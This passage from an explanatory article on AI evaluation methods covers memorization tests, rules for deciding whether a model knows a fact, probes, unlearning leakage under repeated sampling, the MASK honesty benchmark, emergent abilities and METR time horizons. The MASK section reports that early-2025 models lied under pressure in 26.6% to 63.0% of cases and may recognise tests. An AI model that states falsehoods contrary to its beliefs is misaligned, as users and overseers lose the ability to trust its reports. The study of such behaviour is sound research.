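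In the fourth pair of books, age alone didn't raise the scores. *Killer Instinct* appeared in 2006 and was in the training data, but its scores were indistinguishable from those of its author's 2025 novel. Fame might raise them, and *Killer Instinct* is too obscure to test that. But knowing a novel's plot and characters mostly helps a model predict names and events. That knowledge is unlikely to make most of the novel easier to predict than every passage of a later novel with the same hero.

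Quotations on the web could have that effect, but then the model would have memorized the text from the quotations. This would show that the model holds the text, but not that its developer used a copy of the book. Similarly, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag data that merely resembles the training data. They concluded that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar items but not the exact item used in training. Cooper and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting near-duplicates of training text as training text.

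The guarantee also requires candidates to be chosen in the same way as the controls, so it doesn't cover a text that someone has singled out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, randomness in training gives a model a 50% chance of scoring one particular unseen text very highly, while all other unseen texts score low. The false-positive rate estimated from the controls would be zero, but the rate for that text is 50%. An author who tests their own book has singled out a text, so its score is weaker evidence than the same score for a passage drawn at random.

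Niu and colleagues calculate that imperfect matching raises the bound on the false-positive rate by δ, the largest difference between any event's probability under the real scores and its probability under ideally matched scores. If the target is 0.1% and δ is 2%, the false-positive rate is only guaranteed to be at most 2.1%. This is a worst case, but nobody can measure δ for a commercial model, so a certified rate of 0.1% is more precise than the matching can support.

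#### Better controls

The demand for such low rates comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge membership tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or below. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard. For their own test, they trained many models with and without a given item and checked which group the model under test resembled. Comparing models avoids having to match texts, but nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model.

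A version that takes less compute needs only two models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models the same way, except that one model in each pair also received inserted passages from books, biographies and test sets. The same passage can then serve as a candidate in the model that received it and a control in the other. Researchers can therefore check an extraction test on these models before using it on a commercial one.

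Authors and publishers can also prepare evidence before they publish a text. Zhang and colleagues recommend hiding a random string, called a canary, in it. Suppose the owner picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates, and later concludes that the model trained on the text only if it gives that string a higher probability than the other 999. The false-positive rate is then at most 1 in 1,000. Because the choice was random, the other 999 strings are a fair comparison, and the owner doesn't need to find similar text that the model never saw. But the canary has to be in the text before the developer collects the data, so this method can't be used for books that a model has already trained on.

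Some authors, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, have no later book to use as a control. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, the nearest controls are new mysteries by other people. An evaluator can calibrate on several of these and apply the strictest resulting cutoff. The evaluator then has to name the controls when reporting the result, because it shows only that the model predicts the Holmes stories better than it predicts new mysteries in general.

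### Passages below the cutoff

A passage that scores below the cutoff may still be memorized, because another prompt might raise its score, as longer prompts did for *Beloved*. Calibration limits false positives but leaves the rate of false negatives unknown, so a developer can't use this test to show that a model has forgotten someone's personal data.

### Testing many texts at once

The guarantee applies to each passage separately. If an evaluator tests 5,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the model has memorized none of them, about five will still count as memorized on average. The errors also tend to occur together, because all the passages share one cutoff, which will be too low if the set of controls is unlucky.

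Limiting the chance of even one false claim requires many controls. The simplest method divides the acceptable chance by the number of candidates. With 5,000 controls and an acceptable chance of 5%, this method can handle at most 250 candidates. To test all 5,000 Wikipedia passages with a 0.1% chance of any false claim, Cooper and colleagues would have needed about five million controls.

A publisher who wants a list of documents to investigate may accept a small share of wrong entries. For such lists, Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims among all claims. The evaluator sorts the p-values of *m* documents from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank *r* at which the p-value is no higher than (*r*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false claims. The first *r* documents go on the list. The procedure remains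 valid when all documents share the same controls, if those controls are well matched.

The number of controls matters here too. Suppose a publisher tests 100 documents against 99 controls and accepts a share of 10%. The lowest possible p-value is 1%, which the formula allows only from rank 10 onwards. If only nine documents outscore every control and the rest score unremarkably, the list stays empty. With 999 controls, a single document that outscored all of them would make the list.

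## Deciding when a model knows a fact

Unlike a memorized passage, a fact has no fixed wording, and a model often gives different answers to the same question about it. Whether the model counts as knowing the fact depends on which answers the evaluator collects and how many of them must be right.

### One fact, six rules

Suppose an evaluator asks a model who designed the railway station in a small town. The right answer is an architect called Clara Venn. The evaluator finds the following:

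- Greedy decoding gives a wrong name, Paul Orme.
- Of 100 sampled answers, 30 name Venn, 45 name Orme and 25 name other people.
- When the evaluator lists ten architects and asks about each one in turn, the model gives Venn the highest probability of being right.
- Greedy decoding names Venn for one of three wordings of the question.

| Rule | Does the model know the fact? |
|---|---|
| The greedy answer is right | No |
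| At least one sampled answer is right | Yes |
| More than half of the sampled answers are right | No |
| The right answer ranks first among the options | Yes |
| The greedy answer is right for at least one wording | Yes |
| The greedy answer is right for every wording | No |

Researchers use versions of all six rules. The three lenient rules test whether the model contains any information about the fact, and the three strict rules test whether a user could rely on its answer.

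### From one answer to four grades

Early studies checked only a model's top answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this practice to a 2019 study by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". This test is weak because a model may answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded.

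Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded a model's knowledge of each fact on four levels instead of a yes or a no. They found that training Google's PaLM 2-S on new facts made it give more wrong answers about facts it already knew, once it had learned the new ones. To test this, they first had to determine which facts were new to the model. They asked it each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples, and took the greedy answer and 16 sampled ones each time, for 170 answers per question.

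The last column of the table shows how well a model fine-tuned on a natural mix of the four grades answered other questions of each grade.

| Grade | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers are right | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | 14.1% |
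| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | 1.8% |

The model counts as knowing 24%, 47% or 64% of the facts, depending on where the evaluator sets the cutoff. The grades measure something real, since they predict the model's later accuracy. By that measure, a weakly known fact is much closer to an unknown one than to a highly known one. The station fact would be weakly known if greedy decoding failed after every set of examples, and maybe known if it sometimes succeeded.

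Whether a fact gets the lowest grade depends on the number of attempts. If each sampled answer independently had a 1% chance of being right, all 160 would be wrong about 20% of the time. *FAITH* (2026) takes six samples and counts a fact as known if at least one is right. It justifies the number by assuming that a model gives a known answer half the time, which makes the probability of six misses in a row 1.6%. That probability is 12% for the station fact and 74% for a fact that the model gets right 5% of the time.

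*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) takes eight samples and sets higher cutoffs. It classes a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. A fact with one right answer in eight is therefore unknown, though it would have counted as known in the 2024 study.

The station fact, at 30%, is weak by this rule. But an evaluator using eight samples would label it weak only 73% of the time. About 26% of the time, the samples would contain at most one right answer, and the evaluator would label the fact unknown. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated the labelling with new samples, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. An evaluator who wants to identify weak facts therefore needs more samples than one who only wants to find unknown ones.

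### Any wording or every wording

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls knowledge accessible if the model answers correctly in at least one variant of the test. The variants include 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. Labels from about ten variants agreed well with those from the full set.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defends a similar rule. Because the model could write almost anything, one right answer is strong evidence that it has the information, though not that it answers reliably. This argument is weaker when there are few plausible answers. If a question asks for a decade of the twentieth century, a random guess has a 10% chance of being right, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent guesses is right. An evaluator can estimate the effect of luck by scoring the same outputs against the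 right answer to a different question of the same kind.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use both a lenient rule and a strict one. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each prompt. Under the lenient rule, a model *encodes* a fact if more than half of its responses are right for at least one of two prompts that contain the original article text up to the answer. Under the strict rule, it *knows* the fact if more than half are right for each of four questions. Two questions are in one direction, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?", and two are in reverse, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

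| Model | Encodes | Knows | Knows when allowed to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Most of the facts that the strongest models don't know are ones they encode but can't recall. The researchers also tried five cutoffs other than one half. The percentages changed, but the strongest models still encoded nearly all of the facts at a cutoff of 99%.

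The article text could help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that a reader shouldn't be able to guess, and the smallest model got only 14% of them right when given the same text. But a larger model is also better at guessing, so a test on articles published after the training period would be useful here too.

Other evidence suggests that models hold facts they rarely output. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models recall simple facts that are practically unreachable without it, partly because the model first writes related facts that lead it to the answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that using reinforcement learning to reward a model for its occasional right answers can make those answers reliable without teaching it new facts.

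Aijaz and colleagues, by contrast, infer that the five open models they tested have no large store of knowledge they fail to express. They used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with questions in Arabic and English, and classed 67–93% of the facts as unknown, depending on the model. Between 91% and 98% of the unknown facts never came up in eight samples. But eight answers to one wording are weak evidence for the inference, given how much wording and context matter in the other studies. The facts were also more obscure than in those studies, so the models may in fact never have learned most of them.

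### Hidden knowledge

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can look for knowledge that never reaches the output. In *Inside-Out*, the degree of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues compute from pairs of right and wrong answers depends on where the scores come from. They compare three main sources:

- the probability that the model generates the answer;
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked about it;
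- the output of a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers scored two right answers and four wrong ones for Gemma 2 9B, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Source of the scores | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
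|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The model's own verdict | Volvo Buses, tied with BMW Group | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The model therefore knows 38%, 63% or 100% of this fact, depending on the scoring method. The result for the station fact also depends on the method. Generation probability ranks Venn above eight of the nine other architects but below Orme, which gives a degree of knowledge of 0.89, while the model's own verdict gives a degree of 1.

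Across all questions and three models, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every model.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Greedy decoding had an average accuracy of 21.2%, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this only to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to every set of samples that lacked it. This further gain of about eight points comes from answers that the probe could identify but that a user would almost never see.

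However, they tested only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to produce some of its hidden knowledge when given the right context. If so, those facts are hidden only under the wording tested, and an evaluator should try others before concluding that the model can't produce a fact.

### What a probe can show

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. A control task tests for this by training the probe on the same activations with arbitrary labels. If the probe predicts these nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real labels is not evidence that the model knows the fact.

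Aijaz and colleagues tested a probe that predicts, before a model writes anything, whether it knows the answer. The probe gave a randomly chosen known fact a higher score than an unknown one 89–95% of the time, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, the figure fell to about 50%, which is chance. A classifier that saw only the length of the question reached at most 58%, and one that saw only the popularity of the topic at most 60%.

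These controls show that the activations contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, but not that the model holds the answer. A person can tell that a question is about an unfamiliar subject without knowing anything about that subject, and a probe may detect something similar. The test was also easier than it sounds, because it left out the weak facts and compared only known facts with ones the model never got right.

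The probe in *Inside-Out* comes closer to testing knowledge of the fact itself, because it has to choose between answers to the same question. The researchers trained it on other questions so that it couldn't learn the tested facts from the training labels. The probe could still rank the right answer first by luck. Random ranking would do this 9% of the time against ten wrong answers, but only 1% of the time against 100. One suitable control would be to test the probe on facts from after the model's training, where the right answer should come first no more often than by chance.

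### Belief as confidence above a cutoff

Many traditional definitions of knowledge require at least a true belief, and on one influential view, believing something means having confidence in it above some cutoff. Fierro and colleagues apply a version of this view to language models. They count a model as believing a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives, but they don't say how high that confidence must be.

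A confidence cutoff can conflict with a definition based on ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a score of only 0.465. If we treat that score as the model's confidence, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact under the ranking definition but doesn't count as believing it under a 50% cutoff.

#### The lottery paradox

Every cutoff below certainty leads to a problem that the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose you believe anything you are at least 99% confident of, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you believe that each one will lose. If you combine these beliefs, you also believe that all the tickets will lose, but you know that one will win. Raising the cutoff to any *c* below 1 doesn't help, because a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *c*) tickets creates the same problem.

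One solution is to drop the assumption that someone who believes two things separately must also believe them together. An evaluator can then count each claim as known without concluding that the model is right about all of them. For example, if a model is 99% confident of each of 1,000 claims, and its confidence is accurate, the evaluator can reasonably count each one as known while expecting about ten to be wrong.

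The paradox also affects tests that look for contradictions between answers. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails a definition that requires consistent beliefs. But if it were 90% confident of each of those two answers, it might be only 80% confident of both together. With a cutoff of 85%, it would then count as believing each answer but not the combination that causes the contradiction.

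The same model meets two other definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues consider. One requires the model to justify its answer, and it correctly explained why platypuses are mammals. The other requires a belief to lead to mostly correct predictions, and the model meets it because most mammals don't lay eggs. In their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54% of the philosophers said that today's language models don't know things and 11% said they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

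#### Higher stakes

Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, argue that knowing something takes stronger evidence when being wrong would be worse. On this view, you may know that the bank is open on Saturday if nothing depends on it, but not if you have the same evidence and would lose your house by missing a payment. Opponents reply that the stakes change what it is sensible to do but not what you know.

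An evaluator can decide when people can rely on a model's answers without settling this dispute. If a right answer gains one unit and a wrong one loses *L* units, relying on an answer produces a gain on average only if its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The cutoff is 50% if an error loses as much as a right answer gains, 90% if it loses nine times as much and 99% if it loses 99 times as much. A sampled answer to the station question, with a 30% chance of being right, is worth using only if an error loses less than about 0.43 units.

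When a fact is dangerous, such as how to make a toxin, the cutoff for counting a model as knowing it should be lower, because even one right answer in 100 attempts could do harm.

### Unlearning and repeated sampling

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. Developers usually check the result with greedy decoding, which can miss information that sampling brings out, as it does with memorized text. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about bus route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland, which got the new number 669. After unlearning with each of three methods, the greedy answer was irrelevant text, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the number 669.

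To measure such leaks, the researchers sample *n* answers to a question and count the number *c* that reveal the information. They estimate the chance of at least one leak in *k* attempts as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the chance of a leak in 64 attempts is 54%.

They applied this to a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained on facts about fictional authors. They then tried to remove some of the facts with several unlearning methods, three of which are in the table. For comparison, they tested a model trained without the facts they tried to remove. The table shows the average chance that at least one answer implied the correct answer.

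| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The control model in the last row never saw the facts, yet it gave a matching answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 attempts. Most of NPO's 74.5% could therefore come from guesses or from mistakes by the program that judged the answers. This makes it too strong to conclude, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do, that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. NPO exceeds the control by 3.7 points with one attempt and by 12.3 points with 128, which suggests that some information remained and that more attempts reveal more of it. BLUR-NPO stays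 below the control throughout. The bus example has the same weakness, since a model trained without the article also produced 669 in one of its 64 answers.

RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, has the lowest leakage, but its 4.1% is far below the rate expected from a model that didn't know the answers. The method repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains it not to give those that leak, so the model may have learned to avoid the right answer. That makes the information harder to get, which may be enough for some purposes, but it isn't evidence that the information is gone. A conspicuously missing answer could also be a clue.

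The results also depend on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. When *p* was 0.2, leakage barely rose with the number of samples, because often only one token remained to choose from. A test with 128 samples at that setting may therefore reveal little more than greedy decoding.

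### When a false statement is a lie

A model that states something false may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so it needs a test for belief before it can measure honesty.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a prompt that pressures the model to make a false claim, such as by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. The researchers also ask the model about the same matter three times without pressure, and they add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief", and whatever it says under pressure does not count as a lie. One of the six categories has no belief test because the prompt itself supplies the facts (*Depth-Wise Activation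 Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025).

The indirect questions make the test stricter. A model that guesses yes or no at random gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, but gives consistent answers to five questions only about 6% of the time. A model can still answer consistently without knowing the fact. Three sampled answers to the station question would all be "Venn", the correct answer, 2.7% of the time and all be "Orme" 9.1% of the time. If the test counted "Orme" as the model's belief and the model answered "Venn" under pressure, it would count as lying even though its statement was true, because the definition compares a statement with the model's belief, not with the facts.

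Models from early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. These figures depend on the belief test because cases where a model has no belief still count in the total. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If one has a belief in 90% of cases and the other in 60%, their lie rates are 45% and 30%. The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so the second model gets a higher score only because its answers are less consistent.

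Including cases where a model has no belief could distort comparisons between small and large models. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, but larger models also passed the consistency checks more often. Some of the apparent decline in honesty may therefore come from more cases in which a lie was possible. For some analyses, they also calculate lie rates without the cases that lack a belief, which removes this effect.

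To check the method, the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the belief test for this model, but both checks assume that a model answers truthfully without pressure, which may not hold if it recognizes the test. A stricter consistency requirement would make each accusation of lying more reliable, but it would also attribute more false statements to ignorance.

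## Choosing the pass mark for a capability

A capability test usually contains many tasks, such as arithmetic problems or programs to repair. The evaluator has to decide what counts as solving a task, and how often the model must succeed to count as having the capability. A strict rule for what counts as solving each task can make steady progress look like a sudden leap.

### All-or-nothing scoring

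In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that seemed to appear only in larger language models. Performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the scoring rule could produce a sharp rise even if the skill itself had improved smoothly.

Suppose a task has *n* steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *a*, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability *a*^*n*.

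| Accuracy per step | 10-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 95% increases the success rate on the 10-step task from 35% to 60% and on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 8%. A score that gives partial credit for each correct step would rise by five percentage points in both cases. On real tasks, a model can do better than the formula predicts if it checks its work and repairs wrong steps.

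A small test exaggerates how suddenly an ability appears as models get larger. A model that solves 0.5% of tasks has a 61% chance of solving none on a 100-task test, so the evaluator will probably report that the ability is absent. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smaller models did better than chance at arithmetic. When they scored the answers by edit distance instead of accuracy, performance seemed to improve smoothly with model size.

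Scoring an answer as right only if every digit is right can make progress in three-digit addition appear to accelerate. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by 19 points per doubling after that. If a right answer requires three digits, each right independently, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit would then rise by 19 points per doubling at first and by 13 after that, so it would not accelerate.

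Partial credit can give a high score to an answer that is far from correct. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one edit away from the right answer but is off by 7,000. A smooth curve under edit distance shows that the outputs are getting closer to the right string of digits, which may matter little to someone who needs the sum.

Whether a jump in scores counts as sudden also depends on a cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues took a series of models of increasing size, divided the range of their scores by the median difference between neighbouring models, and called an ability emergent if the result was above 100. Berti and colleagues find this too strict and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also qualify. But their own example of a jump, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gives only 8.5, which is below even the looser cutoff.

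### Leaps that remain under continuous scores

Some sudden improvements remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training on two multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy and the probability that the model assigned to the right option. Both improved markedly only after the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. The answer to each question is a single letter, so multiplying the probabilities of many output tokens can't explain the result. But a question may still require several hidden steps that all have to succeed, so even the probability of the right letter could rise late.

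Berti and colleagues describe further evidence from 2025 and 2026. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above it, memorization jumped, and the jump also appeared in a continuous measure of error. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models of each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the models split into a cluster that had learned the task and a cluster that hadn't. The chance that a model learned the task rose smoothly with size, so a developer who trained one model of each size would see a jump, while the average over many training runs would rise gradually.

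Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Pooling the models could hide leaps that happen at different model sizes in different families, so this is weak evidence against leaps within a single family. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported leaps but not all, and that nobody can yet tell in general which ones reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

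Someone watching for a dangerous capability should score each step of a task as well as the finished result, because a score of zero on a strict test doesn't show how far the model is from passing. Scoring the steps will give early warning of some capabilities, but others may still appear abruptly.

### One success or every success

If a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in six attempts is 1 − 0.4^6, or 99.6%. Its chance of succeeding in all six is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. With a pass mark of 50%, the model passes if it is scored on a single attempt or if one success in six is enough, but it fails if all six must succeed. Researchers often write the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed as pass^*k*.

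An attacker trying to break into a computer system needs only one attempt to work, so the right measure is success in at least one of *k* attempts, with *k* set by the attacker's budget and by how many failed attempts the defender would miss. An agent that processes payments overnight without supervision has to be right every time, so the measure should be success in all *k* attempts. For an assistant whose user reads each answer, the success rate of the first attempt matters most. If the user can easily spot a bad answer and ask again, success in one of two or three attempts is also relevant.

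An attacker needs a model that succeeds 3% of the time to have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The payments agent needs a success rate of 99.95% to have a 95% chance of 100 successes in a row. A model can therefore be dangerous in the hands of an attacker at a success rate far too low for anyone to trust it to work alone.

An evaluator shouldn't use a model's average over many tasks to calculate how often it succeeds at least once or every time. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of about the length that GPT-5 completes half the time, it always succeeded on a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks and every time on about one third. If each attempt were an independent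 coin flip, those figures would be 98% and 2% for six attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the model and the task's length. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, and a model that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again. Evaluators need repeated attempts at each task to measure this consistency.

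### Time horizons

METR's main measure fixes the success rate and asks how long a task can be before the model falls below it. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

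1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

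As Nguyen and Fithian write it, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

At a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*₅₀) = *α*/*β*. At 80%, the odds are 4, so log₂(*t*₈₀) = (*α* − ln 4)/*β*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the ratio of the two horizons:

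*t*₅₀ / *t*₈₀ = 2^(ln 4 / *β*)

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope. It is 2.6 for a steep slope of 1 and 11 for a slope of 0.4. Two models with the same 50% horizon of two hours could therefore have 80% horizons of 46 minutes and 11 minutes.

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. The ratio is about 5.5, which implies a slope of about 0.57. The same curve then gives a horizon for any other pass mark:

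| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The values for 20%, 90% and 99% are calculated from the formula, not measured. METR (2026) warns that even the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers a model's 80% horizon.

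#### Why 50%

The main advantage of a 50% pass mark is that the horizon can be measured more reliably. With GPT-5's slope, an error of one percentage point in the success rate moves the 50% horizon by about 5% and the 80% horizon by about 8%. At 99%, mistaking a success rate of 99% for 98% changes the horizon by a factor of 2.4. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

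A model that passes at 50% may still be too unreliable for real work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The earlier rule for relying on an answer, *L*/(1 + *L*), gives a cutoff of 98% when a failure loses 49 times as much as a success gains.

The choice of pass mark matters less for comparing models. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with one slope for all models predicted new results better than curves with a separate slope for each. If the slope is the same, moving from 50% to 80% divides every horizon by the same number, so the ranking and the rate of progress don't change. METR also finds very similar trends at both levels. But the pass mark can still determine whether a statement such as "this model can do two-hour tasks" is true.

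However, equal ratios don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a slightly different pass mark could give a very different horizon.

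#### Current horizons

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If success rates still fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. That difference is about two and a half doublings, so models would reach a given task length about nine months later at the stricter pass mark.

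Earlier estimates had wide margins of error. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 12, more than twice the effect of moving GPT-5's pass mark from 50% to 80%. Few of METR's older tasks were long, which made it hard to tell strong models apart.

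The horizons also depend on how the human times are calculated. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it averages the times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

The kind of work can matter more than any of these choices. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with ones based on data about work inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on a different index into time horizons.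 Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete. If these made up more than a fifth of all requests, even the most capable model would have no 80% horizon, though its 50% horizon might still be long.

### Work as good as a person's

An evaluator can require work that meets the standard expected of people, instead of choosing a percentage. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks test whether a model can gather context and use tools as an employee would. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average.

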